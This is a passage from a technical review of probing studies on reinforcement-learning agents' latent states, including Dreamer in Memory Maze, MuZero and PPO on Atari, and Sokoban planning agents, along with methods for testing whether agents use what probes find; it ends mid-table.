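For the probes, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in each of these two maze sizes. A scripted program moved the agent to random points in the maze, with some noise in its actions. The agent covered the maze widely and often returned to places it had already visited. Each step includes the image and action, along with the true wall layout, the agent's position and heading, and the objects' positions. For each maze size, the researchers used 29,000 episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

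They trained the RSSM of DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, on these recordings, froze it, and fitted two kinds of probe. One predicts whether each tile of the maze is a wall, and the other predicts where each object is relative to the agent. Only the second half of each test episode is scored, because the model's state can't contain information about parts of the maze the agent hasn't seen yet.

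The RSSM trains on stretches of 48 steps. In ordinary training, its state resets to zero at the start of every stretch. Pasukonis and colleagues also tried truncated backpropagation through time (TBTT), in which the final state of one stretch becomes the starting state of the next. In testing, both versions carry their state through all 1,000 steps.

| Model | Walls, 9x9 | Walls, 15x15 | Objects, 9x9 ($R^2$) | Objects, 15x15 ($R^2$) |
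|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 80.8% | 78.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| RSSM, state reset in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| RSSM, state carried over (TBTT) | 94.0% | 80.5% | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Recurrent model trained on the true answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.99 | 0.86 |

(The $R^2$ values come from dividing each published squared error by that of the constant guess.)

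The constant guess does well on walls because most tiles are the same in nearly every maze, so the number of wrong tiles is a clearer comparison. Of the 81 tiles in the small maze, the constant guess gets about 16 wrong, while predictions from the current image get 13 wrong, those from the RSSM with resets 9, and those from the RSSM with carried-over states 5. The carried-over state therefore holds most of what varies in the layout, including walls the agent cannot currently see.

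In the large maze, the RSSM with carried-over states still gets about 44 of 225 tiles wrong, compared with 49 for the constant guess, so it has learned very little of the layout. Even the model trained on the true answers gets about 26 wrong, so the task itself is part of the difficulty. The agent may not visit every part of a maze this large in a 1,000-step recording.

### Why the probe receives the agent's position

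Pasukonis and colleagues gave the probe the agent's true position and heading as extra inputs when it predicted the wall layout. The layout is a map with fixed coordinates, and the agent cannot tell from its first-person view where on that map it started. Without the extra inputs, the state could encode every wall correctly relative to the agent and the probe would still be unable to place the walls on the map. With them, the wall score measures memory of the layout without requiring the agent to know its own coordinates.

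This also explains why they rejected linear probes. Suppose the agent is walking along a corridor and the state encodes how far ahead the next wall is. Tile 7 is a wall if the agent is on tile 5 and the wall is two tiles ahead, or if the agent is on tile 6 and the wall is one tile ahead. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can add up evidence for each of these facts but cannot represent which ones occur together. They instead used a probe with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

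A network of that size might compute the map itself, so Pasukonis and colleagues ran two checks on the small maze. They varied the number of layers, and accuracy rose up to four layers but little beyond that. They also fitted the four-layer probe to an untrained RSSM, where it did only marginally better than the constant guess. The probe evidently cannot extract a map from just any recurrent state, but it may still partly assemble one from a less organized record in the trained state.

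*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. It tests FloWM, a world model that stores moving blocks in a grid of learned features. A linear probe restricted to a block's own cell found 66 per cent of the blocks outside the camera's view, while a convolutional probe that could read the whole grid found 89 per cent. For blocks in view, the two probes scored 96 and 97 per cent. The paper recommends reporting which probe was used and scoring hidden objects separately. The Memory Maze scores average over visible and hidden walls, so their fairest baseline is the image-only row.

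The object scores need a further control, because the target is each object's position relative to the agent. If agent and objects are spread over the maze independently and in the same way, each with variance $V$, their relative position has variance $2V$. A model that knows the agent's position and heading but nothing about the objects can guess that every object is at the centre of the maze. Its squared error is then $V$, which gives

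$$R^2=1-\frac{V}{2V}=0.5.$$

The RSSM's 0.74 in the small maze is well above this, so its state must contain information about the objects themselves. Its 0.48 in the large maze could come entirely from information about the agent's position. The image-only probe scored 0.13 there, which suggests that the object probe either did not receive the agent's position or made little use of it. The calculation is rough, since agents and objects do not occupy exactly the same tiles. Fitting an object probe to only the agent's true position and heading would give the proper baseline.

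### DreamerV3 and other recurrent networks

*Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) repeated the probes with an RSSM based on DreamerV3 and states carried over in training. The results were slightly better than DreamerV2's, with wall accuracies of 95.0 per cent in the small maze and 81.7 per cent in the large one. The object errors correspond to $R^2$ values of 0.77 and 0.50.

The same paper tested S4WM, which replaces Dreamer's recurrent network with S4, a state-space model designed for long sequences. The probe did worse on it, with 88.4 per cent accuracy on the walls of the small maze. But the probe was given only the output of S4WM's last layer, while S4WM carries information from step to step in a separate hidden state, typically 64 times as large. In a variant, S5WM, this hidden state is small enough to probe directly. When the probe used this hidden state, wall accuracy rose to 98.3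 per cent in the small maze, and the object scores rose to an $R^2$ of 0.92 and 0.61.

The change from S4 to S5 also altered the model, so the choice of input may not explain the whole improvement. It is still a plausible explanation, because S4WM showed good memory in a planning task where an agent had to pick the right key for a door. S4WM succeeded every time in all three versions of the task, while the RSSM succeeded in 0, 60 and 43 per cent of cases. A poor probe score on one layer's output is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten something. The researcher first has to find out which numbers the model carries forward.

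### Training the state to encode the objects

Pasukonis and colleagues also trained complete agents in the mazes for 100 million steps each. In one version, they added the object probe's error to the training loss and let its gradients change the RSSM. Dreamer here means DreamerV2, and IMPALA is a model-free agent. The human scores come from one person, who played ten episodes at each maze size.

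| Player | 9x9 | 11x11 | 13x13 | 15x15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, state reset in training | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, carried over, with probe loss | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Shortest path, with full knowledge of the maze | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

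The probe loss raised the score in the 11x11 maze from 31.4 to 44.5, about the human level. The architecture and state size were unchanged, so the ordinary agent's state could have held more information about the objects than its own losses trained it to store. The policy also used that information once it was available. Pasukonis and colleagues conclude that memory limits Dreamer's performance in these mazes.

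That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not isolate memory. To predict where an object lies relative to the agent, the RSSM must also recognize the object and track the agent's movements, and the probe loss trains all of these abilities at once. In the 15x15 maze, the agent with the probe loss still scored only 14.7, so something else limits its score there.

IMPALA did better than the ordinary Dreamer in the two largest mazes. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that a model-free agent such as IMPALA keeps only what its task requires, while Dreamer's reconstruction loss fills the state with other details and shortens its memory. They did not test this by probing IMPALA.

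DreamerV3 has produced similar results. In *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026) trained it with carried-over states for the same number of steps, and it scored 33.0 in the 11x11 maze and 6.0 in the 15x15 maze. Recall to Imagine (R2I), a Dreamer variant built on a state-space model, reached 42.0 in the largest maze after 400 million steps.

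Burchi and colleagues raised R2I's score to 54.1, the closest yet to the human player, by continuing to train the agent during each test episode. They freeze the encoder and decoder and update the recurrent and dynamics networks on what the agent has just seen. This complicates probing because part of the agent's memory of the maze is now in the weights. The weights also differ at the end of each episode, so a probe fitted on states from some episodes may fail on others even if every state contains the layout.

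### A null result on Crafter

Crafter is a simplified 2D game in the style of Minecraft, and its screen shows only the player's surroundings. In the student project *Investigating the Understanding of Spatio-temporal Information in World Models*, Nonaka, Imadate and Ogawa tried to read the player's map coordinates from DreamerV3. They probed the deterministic and stochastic parts of its latent state separately at two stages of training, using linear and nonlinear probes on 9,712 samples.

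The average $R^2$ over the two coordinates was between −0.005 and 0 for the deterministic part and between 0.22 and 0.24 for the stochastic part. Nonaka and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 does not store useful representations of space and time. They also say that the nonlinear probe improved the scores for the deterministic part, but their tables show slightly lower coordinate scores with that probe, and all the differences are too small to matter.

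The result is surprising, since the deterministic part is Dreamer's memory and the place where one would expect to find a record of the player's movements. The likely cause is in the method. Nonaka and colleagues write that they passed "randomly sampled image vectors" through the model. If they processed each image separately from a blank state, the deterministic part was

$$d_1=\mathrm{seq}(d_0,z_0,a_0),$$

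where $d_0$, $z_0$ and $a_0$ are the same blank values every time. The image does not appear in this formula, because it affects only $z_1$. All 9,712 images would then have produced exactly the same deterministic state.

A probe with a constant input can only predict the mean of its training data. With a random split of this size, that gives an average $R^2$ of about −0.0006, because the means of the training and test sets differ slightly. At the earlier stage of training, the linear probe scored −0.00065 and −0.00006 on the two coordinates, which fits a constant input well. At the later stage it scored −0.0059 and −0.0009, which is somewhat lower than a constant input should give, but still close. A varying state with no information about position could produce similar scores, so these scores do not prove that the history was missing.

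Feeding the saved images in order would not have solved the problem either, because Nonaka and colleagues saved one frame every 100 steps, so the model would have missed 99 per cent of the frames and actions.

On this reading, the score of 0.22 to 0.24 for the stochastic part measures how much a single image reveals about the player's location. The score may be too high, because Nonaka and colleagues split the samples at random instead of by episode.

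The time probe scored about 0 on both parts of the state, but its target may not have been elapsed time. The paper describes the target both as elapsed time and as an episode count. The errors from always guessing the same value fit targets spread evenly between 0 and about 260, as a running count of episodes would be. Elapsed times in episodes of varying length would include more low values than high ones. DreamerV3 gets no information from the game about how many episodes came before the current one, so we wouldn't expect any probe to recover such a count.

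Three checks would settle whether DreamerV3 tracks its position in Crafter:

1. Compute the variance of each number in the deterministic part over the existing samples. If it is zero throughout, the null result is an artefact.
2. Replay complete episodes frame by frame with the recorded actions, carry the state forward, and test the probe on episodes it was not trained on.
3. Reset the state 1, 10 or 100 steps before the step being probed. If the score rises with the length of the history, the rise shows how far back the useful information goes.

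The actions-only baseline matters here because Crafter starts the player at the centre of the map, so counting moves alone gives a fair estimate of position unless an obstacle blocks the way.

The score would probably be better with an intact history. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) fitted linear decoders to the recurrent states of model-free agents that search for food. The decoders recovered an agent's position relative to its starting point and did better than chance even for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

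### Dreamer variants without reconstruction

I found no study that probes MuDreamer or Dreamer-CDP, two versions of DreamerV3 that learn without reconstructing the screen, for named environment variables. The available evidence comes from task scores and from decoders that do not affect training.

Burchi and Timofte tested MuDreamer on control tasks after replacing the background with videos of driving cars. Its decoded images showed the robot's body against a plain or blurred background, while DreamerV3's decoder reproduced details of the video and lost the body. The rewards suggest that the decoder wasn't the only problem, since MuDreamer averaged 517 over 20 tasks and DreamerV3 averaged 84. In a task where the agent must catch a small ball in a cup, the scores were 905 and 28.

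In another experiment, Burchi and Timofte quadrupled the weight of the loss term that makes MuDreamer's posterior easier to predict. The decoder then sometimes drew the floor and the robot's shadow as plain surfaces, which suggests that this term removes details from the state.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) trained the recurrent memory to predict the encoder's output for the next image, before any random sampling. On Crafter, whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements, Dreamer-CDP reached 16.2 per cent, DreamerV3 14.5 and MuDreamer 7.3. Removing the new prediction loss cut Dreamer-CDP's score to 3.2 per cent, while stopping the reward loss from shaping the state cut it only to 12.7. The state therefore seems to get most of its usefulness from predicting the next image's encoding. The paper uses decoded images only as illustrations, so it is unknown whether the state includes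 the player's position or inventory.

The best evidence on memory in these variants comes from NE-Dreamer, which also predicts the encoding of the next image but uses a transformer that takes earlier states as input. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared it with DreamerV3 and *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which aligns each state with the encoding of the current image. They trained the agents on four navigation tasks in 3D rooms, froze them, and fitted a new decoder to each agent's states.

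In the images decoded from NE-Dreamer, the objects that mattered for the task stayed in place. In those from the other two agents, an object could appear at one step and fade at the next, even though the scene had not changed. Bredis and colleagues attribute this difference to the losses, because a model can better predict the next encoding if it retains information about anything that will be visible again. NE-Dreamer also earned much higher rewards on all four tasks, and most of this advantage disappeared when they trained it to match the current encoding instead of the next one.

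The image comparison uses a few example sequences and has no error score. A decoder can also leave out a small object that the state contains, as in the Breakout screens decoded from MuZero. A much stronger test would train a classifier to identify the object from the state and report its accuracy by the number of steps since the object was last visible.

NE-Dreamer's advantage does not extend to every environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* found that DreamerV3 generally outperformed both NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer on Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, after the agents had explored without task rewards.

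*Reading the Room* (2026) fitted linear probes to the deterministic part of a recurrent world model to predict the model's surprise at each observation, rather than a variable of the environment.

### Memory during imagination

All the Memory Maze probes used encoded states. Dreamer's policy learns from unrolled states, which must preserve information about walls seen earlier without receiving new images. Burchi and colleagues show a case in which DreamerV3 fails to do this. When an imagined path returned to its starting point, the predicted view no longer matched what the agent had seen there.

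They also measured the mismatch between prior and posterior over 64 predicted steps in the largest maze. For R2I, it grew quickly after about 20 steps, and training during the episode reduced it substantially. The measure covers everything in the stochastic part, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model lost the walls, the objects or the agent's position. *On Memory* (Laird and Clark, 2025), which compares memory mechanisms for transformer world models by the quality of recalled images, acknowledges the same weakness in its scores.

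Results from a video model suggest that encoded and unrolled states can differ sharply in what they retain. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2, which predicts the encodings of hidden parts of a video, tracks an object after it disappears from view. In the predictor's output, the measured probability that the object was still there fell from 0.92 to 0 within two steps, or about half a second. The encoder's states still revealed the contents of a closed box for 3.5 seconds.

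The corresponding test for Dreamer needs only the existing Memory Maze dataset. The researcher would encode the first half of an episode, unroll the RSSM along recorded actions that lead around a loop, and apply both reused and refitted wall probes at every step. Tiles that the agent saw only before the unroll should count separately, because only memory can supply them.

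## Comparing with agents that learn no model

A probe that can locate the ball from MuZero's latent state provides little evidence about the effect of model learning unless the same probe does worse on a comparable model-free agent. Very few studies have made that comparison.

### Building a matched pair

MuZero's Atari encoder receives 32 colour frames and the actions between them, while DQN (deep Q-network, the standard agent that learns a score for each action) usually receives four greyscale frames. With that input, DQN cannot encode colour and has less history from which to estimate speed. For a fair comparison, both agents need the same images, number of past frames and past actions.

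Training is harder to match because one agent usually plays better after the same number of frames, and by the time the other catches up, it has trained on more data. The researcher can save both agents at regular intervals and compare them at equal training data and again at equal score. A difference that appears in both comparisons is more likely to come from learning a model.

The model-free agent that Schrittwieser and colleagues trained on Ms. Pacman used a different loss from MuZero and did no search. A closer comparison would be an agent that learns from MuZero's own recorded games. Its encoder and prediction network would train on the same policy and value targets, but only for the current step, which means setting $K=0$ in MuZero's loss. Any difference in probe scores would then come from training on unrolled states. I have found no published version of this test.

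Dreamer needs to be compared with two matched agents that have no dynamics network, because its decoder could preserve a variable even if the agent never predicted anything. One would learn only from rewards, and the other would also learn to reconstruct the current screen.

Both agents should be probed on the same episodes, half of them from each agent's play. Each half should be scored separately, because an encoder may be less accurate on screens that its own agent never reaches.

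A model-free agent's hidden layer may also contain information about the future. To test this, one can fit a probe to predict the ball's position $k$ steps later from the hidden layer and the next $k$ recorded actions. The same test can be run on MuZero's encoded state. If a probe on MuZero's unrolled state predicts the position no better than either of these probes, the dynamics network has no measurable advantage on that variable.

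### False differences in numbers

**Layer width.** Suppose that every number in two hidden layers equals the ball's height, with a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 256. A linear probe can average $n$ such numbers, which reduces the noise variance to $256/n$ and gives

$$R^2=\frac{n}{n+256}.$$

For a DQN layer with 512 numbers, $R^2$ is 0.67. For MuZero's flattened grid of 9,216 numbers, it is 0.97, although each number is exactly as informative as in DQN. Picking 512 of MuZero's numbers at random brings its score down to 0.67. Reducing the grid to 512 principal components would not, because the first component would already be an average over all 9,216 numbers. (This assumes enough frames to avoid overfitting.)

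**Quality of play.** Suppose the probes on both agents have a typical error of 10 pixels, or a mean squared error of 100. The weaker agent loses most points soon after the serve, so the ball's position has a variance of only 400 in its games. The stronger agent plays long rallies, so the variance is 2,000. When each probe is tested on its own agent's games, the $R^2$ scores are $1-100/400=0.75$ for the weaker agent and $1-100/2000=0.95$ for the stronger one, even though the probes are equally precise.

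**Architecture.** An untrained copy of each network shows how much of a difference existed before training, as in this invented example:

| Agent | $R^2$, untrained copy | $R^2$, trained agent | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.80 | 0.90 | from 0.20 to 0.10 |
| DQN | 0.60 | 0.80 | from 0.40 to 0.20 |

The trained MuZero scores 0.10 higher than the trained agent that learns no model, but training halved the unexplained share in both. MuZero's lead comes from its architecture, which preserved more of the input even before training.

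### PPO on 22 Atari games

The only published probe scores for a model-free agent on named Atari variables seem to be in an appendix by Anand and colleagues. They probed the PPO agent that had supplied their expert play. The comparison is better matched than most, because the same convolutional encoder also served as the basis for their other methods, and all the probes used frames from the PPO agent's games. These are the F1 scores for four of the games and the average over all 22:

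| Game | PPO's game score | Untrained encoder | PPO agent | Next-image predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average of 22 games | – | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The PPO agent's features did worse than the untrained encoder's in 20 of the 22 games. The next-image predictor scored twice as high as PPO on average. An autoencoder that reconstructed only the current image scored 0.38, so prediction seems to have helped more than reconstruction alone.

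PPO almost certainly had some information about the ball in Pong despite its low probe score, because it won by the maximum margin of 21 points. The probe treats each of the 256 possible values of a byte as a separate class, so missing by one pixel counts as a complete failure. If the ball's position is spread evenly over 160 columns, a probe that always placed the ball one pixel too far left would have an F1 of about 0 but an $R^2$ of 0.9995. PPO may also only need to represent whether the ball is above or below its paddle, so a probe for that difference in height would be a fairer test.

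For the same reason, PPO's F1 score in Pong cannot be compared with the $R^2$ scores that Zhang reported for the world model IRIS. A comparison would require fitting the same regression probe to both networks.

How far PPO's features fall below the untrained encoder also depends on reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye and Venture, where the agent's average score was zero or negative, its features scored 0.35 lower than the encoder on average, compared with 0.06 lower in the other 18 games. A plausible explanation is that training kept changing the weights while the rewards did little to make the network preserve information about the screen. Plain MuZero could have the same problem, since it also learns from rewards, values and policies. The gap between PPO and the next-image predictor is therefore evidence about image prediction, not about learned models in general.

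Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary. PPO's Tennis score of 0.66 also needs checking, because it is higher than the 0.61 scored by the encoder trained directly on the labels.

No similar table has turned up for DQN or IMPALA, although suitable networks exist. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) collects agents trained by several model-free algorithms, including A2C, IMPALA and Ape-X. The agents share a basic architecture of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the paper's analysis tools already use the console's memory. Adding a MuZero or Dreamer encoder of the same size would give the missing comparison. IMPALA would also be worth probing in Memory Maze, where it outscored the ordinary Dreamer in the two largest mazes.

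### Adding a generative model to a model-free agent

Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) came close to a direct test in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*. They added a second recurrent network to IMPALA, an agent whose recurrent state supplies both the policy and the value estimate. The second network starts from the agent's state, receives only the actions that follow, and learns to predict a future image. The prediction errors train the agent's recurrent state, but the agent never plans with the predictions, so the design separates the effect of learning a model from that of planning with one.

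How far ahead the network predicts should affect how much the agent needs to remember. The last few images are usually enough to predict the next one, but predicting a view many steps away, after the agent has turned a corner, requires some record of the layout.

The probes came from a separate experiment without reinforcement learning. A scripted program moved through a city of randomly placed coloured buildings, and the researchers trained several models on its first-person views. They fitted a small network to predict position and orientation, and a decoder to draw a top-down map. Neither could alter the model's state.

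Predicting further ahead improved both position and map decoding for every loss, up to a point. With a contrastive loss, position decoding was the most accurate, but the maps were poor. Gregor and colleagues suggest that this loss rewards a model for telling one moment from another, which is easier if the model tracks its location. The model can tell cities apart without mapping them. The generative loss gave the best maps, especially with an added memory module.

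All of these models learned to predict, so the results show that the choice of prediction loss matters, but not what a model-free agent would have encoded. Gregor and colleagues compared agents with and without the generative model in 3D navigation and building tasks. The model made learning considerably faster, but they reported no probe scores for these comparisons.

Decoding maps during reinforcement learning gave mixed results. The error varied a lot during training, and predicting further ahead improved the maps without improving play. One possible reason given in the paper is that the agent's representation changed faster than the decoder could adapt. Fitting a new decoder to a frozen copy of the agent at each stage would avoid that problem.

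### EfficientZero V2 and a double DQN against brain data

In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained EfficientZero V2 and a double DQN, a more stable variant of DQN, on the same grid-world games. Both received one binary map per type of object, so neither had to learn to recognize objects from pixels. The researchers searched over 256 training configurations for each agent and game. They then ran the trained networks on recorded human games and used the hidden layers to predict the players' brain activity, measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI).

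Using the same human games for both agents is good practice, but the agents were not closely matched. EfficientZero V2 had three easier warm-up levels for each game, and the double DQN did not. EfficientZero V2 solved 80 per cent of the levels, averaged over games, compared with 47 per cent for the double DQN. The search also chose the number of input frames separately for each agent, so their histories could differ. The main results use each agent's best layer, which favours EfficientZero V2 because it has more layers to choose from, spread over four networks.

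The brain predictions were too weak for a useful comparison. EfficientZero V2's encoder did best of the reinforcement-learning agents, but its correlation with the measured activity was below 0.015, or about 0.02 per cent of the variance. Large language models reached correlations of 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas. The only untrained models Botos and colleagues tested were language models, and these did about as well as the trained game-playing agents. It is therefore unclear whether training either agent improved the prediction.

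Even a large difference would not show which game variables the agents encode. A network could represent every object's position exactly and still predict brain activity poorly, because the scanner's signal also depends on what the player attends to, remembers and feels. The input maps already contain the current positions, so a more informative use of the same recordings would be to fit probes for something the current grid does not show directly, such as where the fleeing birds in the game Chase will be five steps later.

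### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Some model-free agents represent the future. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies one that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with three layers that each keep 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs the three layers three times before each move. It has no explicit model, but earlier work found that such agents outperform MuZero in Sokoban.

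Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The possible labels were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

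The smallest probes received only the 32 numbers at the square in question and had 160 weights, so they could not have worked out a route by themselves. They did far better than equivalent probes on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares barely improved the result, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the corresponding square.

The raw board is a weak baseline because a probe that receives one square of it has no information about the walls and boxes elsewhere, while the recurrent network has already combined information from across the board. An untrained DRC would be a stricter control because it mixes information in the same way.

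The target also differs from the variables in most other probing studies. The future position of a ball in Pong depends partly on physics, whereas a box in Sokoban moves only when the agent pushes it. A probe can therefore predict the box's path by decoding the agent's planned moves. This still requires the agent to represent how its actions will affect the boxes several moves ahead, but it does not show that the agent could predict the results of moves it would never choose.

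Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another trained DRC agent and found how it builds such routes. Across its three layers, the agent stores 96 numbers at each square, called channels. Of these channels, 59 represent parts of a planned path, and only eight mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes or the agent. For example, one channel might be active wherever a box should move right, and researchers can read it directly, without fitting a probe.

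Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of a target. The network first activates the "push right" channel at the box and next to the target. Its convolutional weights then extend this activity rightward from the box and leftward from the target, one square at a time, until the two segments meet. If a wall blocks the route, negative activity spreads back along the route and erases it, leaving room for another. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

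The weights that move activity one square to the right encode where a box ends up after a push to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a learned transition model. This model extends routes but does not predict the whole board after an arbitrary action. The team analysed one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that the designers of a model-based agent decide where its model is. Researchers had to find the one in the Sokoban agent. "Model-free" therefore describes how an agent was built and trained, and such an agent may still have learned part of a model. The DRC's design makes learning one easier than in most agents, because its memory has the shape of the board and it computes for several rounds before acting. An ordinary DQN, which processes its input only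 once, may not develop anything similar.

### When Q-values determine the dynamics

A theoretical result suggests that the outputs of some model-free agents also contain information about the environment's dynamics. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state, are compatible with only one set of dynamics.

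In a simple example, a door leads to either room X or room Y. The exit is two steps from both rooms, reaching it earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Either room is then worth 0.9, so going through the door has a Q-value of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ in both cases. It is therefore impossible to tell from the Q-values which room lies behind the door.

Now the agent also learns to reach a lamp, which is one step from X and three steps from Y. For this goal, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.81, so the Q-value of the door is 0.9 if it leads to X and 0.729 if it leads to Y. We can therefore tell from the Q-value which room the door leads to. If the door leads to X with probability $p$ and to Y otherwise, its Q-value for the lamp is $0.9p+0.729(1-p)$, and a value of 0.8145 means that $p=0.5$. With more possible rooms, it takes more goals to find all the unknown probabilities.

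In general, each goal $g$ supplies one equation for the transition probabilities $P$:

$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)\big].$$

Everything except $P$ is known from the agent and its reward functions. If the Q-values are exact, the number of goals needed to determine $P$ depends on the environment:

- With finitely many states and no randomness, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The exceptions include rewards that make two states equally valuable, as the exit did.
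- With finitely many states and random transitions, it generally takes as many goals as there are states, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states.
- With continuous states and no randomness, a finite set of goals is enough for certain smooth rewards. For the common reward that pays out within a fixed distance of the goal, the proof requires goals that cover the whole state space.
- With continuous states and random transitions, the proofs apply only if the agent follows the same policy for every goal.

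In practice, Letcher and colleagues extract the dynamics by holding the Q-values fixed and adjusting a candidate model until it satisfies the equation, a method they call P-learning. In Reacher, they trained agents on only four goals, all fingertip positions. The Q-values were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012.

That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the arm moves little in one step. If each variable changes by 1 per cent of its standard deviation per step, predicting no change gives an error of only 0.0001. Planning is a better test, because a model that predicts no movement would be useless for it. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal on three new goals, including reaching a certain joint velocity, a type of goal the original agent had never trained on.

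In Mountain Car, Letcher and colleagues extracted one model from an agent trained on positions and another from an agent trained on velocities. By squared error, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with different goals can encode nearly the same model. But the shared error could also come from P-learning, the method used to extract both models. Running P-learning on exact Q-values would show how much error it adds.

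P-learning uses Q-values, policies and rewards over the environment's true states, which the researcher must already know how to describe. It does not use hidden layers. Its success therefore shows that the agent's outputs constrain the dynamics. It does not show that a probe could find the next state in a hidden layer. Similarly, *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to extract an approximate model from the policy alone if the agent can achieve many multi-step goals, but its guarantee becomes trivial for agents that pursue only single-step goals.

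We can infer little about an ordinary Atari agent from either result. DQN pursues a single goal, the game score, and many screens have nearly the same value. It also receives only a few recent frames, while Letcher and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state. PPO and IMPALA do not learn Q-values. MuZero has the same ambiguity as DQN, because it learns from one reward function and value equivalence allows many models. In this theory, the variety of goals matters more than whether the agent has a dynamics network.

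### How strong the evidence for a difference is

The best-supported difference is between training losses. On the same Atari frames and with the same basic encoder, training to predict the next image made the game's variables much easier to decode linearly than training with PPO did. Dreamer also learns to predict and reconstruct images, so it plausibly has an advantage too, but nobody has tested it against a matched model-free agent in this way.

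There is no good evidence that probes recover the true variables better or worse from MuZero than from agents that learn no model. MuZero's loss does not reward preserving the screen any more than PPO's does, but it requires the encoded state to support predictions several steps ahead. EfficientZero's consistency loss could bring it closer to Dreamer. Comparing MuZero with its $K=0$ twin would directly test the effect of unrolling, and adding the consistency loss to the full agent would show how much that loss contributes.

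The Sokoban results show that agents without a built-in model can also represent the future. Unlike DQN, MuZero and Dreamer have a separate network that accepts any action and returns a predicted state. This makes their predictions easier to test than those of a model-free agent, even when both encode the same variables.

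## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A high probe score shows that a researcher can extract a variable from the latent state, but the agent's value, policy and dynamics networks may not respond to that part of the state. To find out, researchers change the latent state and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Accurate probes along unused directions

Suppose a ball's height $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the latent state has two numbers. The first is $y$ plus noise with variance 0.1. The second is exactly $y/1000$. The value head uses only the first number.

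Without a penalty, a linear probe gives the second number a weight of 1,000 and the first a weight of zero, and its $R^2$ is 1. Editing the latent state along this probe's direction to raise the ball by one unit changes the second number by 0.001 and doesn't change the value estimate. With a ridge penalty of 0.01 per training frame, the penalty on a weight of 1,000 would exceed the error it removes, so the probe gives the first number a weight of 0.90 and the second 0.01. Its $R^2$ drops to 0.91, but its direction is now almost exactly the one the value head uses.

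Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the general rule. Along each principal component of the latent states, the probe's weight is

$$\frac{\text{covariance with the variable}}{\text{variance of the component}+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Without the penalty $\lambda$, a component that hardly varies gets a large weight from even a slight covariance.

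They tested this on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The probed variable was the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, so the correct output after any change to it is known exactly. The probe without a penalty had a prediction error about 40 times lower than the best ridge probe's. But when they edited the network along each probe's directions, the error in the network's outputs was about 110 times larger with the unpenalized probe than with the ridge probe. Overfitting cannot explain this, because the data contained every possible sequence up to the maximum length.

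Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that makes the edits work best. This choice should use separate episodes from the final test. Standardizing each latent number usually improves a ridge probe's predictions, but it can make the edits worse. In the two-number example, it would make the faint copy as large as the main one and remove the penalty's effect.

### Shifting, erasing and swapping

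The basic edit moves a latent state $h$ along a direction $w$ of length 1:

$$h'=h+\alpha w .$$

If the probe is $\hat y=v\cdot h+b$, the direction is $w=v/\lVert v\rVert$, and the edit changes the decoded variable by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert$. For a probe with $\lVert v\rVert=0.5$ pixels per unit, moving the ball by 8 pixels takes $\alpha=16$. Three common interventions differ only in how they set $\alpha$:

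| Edit | Size of $\alpha$ | Expected result if the agent uses the variable |
|---|---|---|
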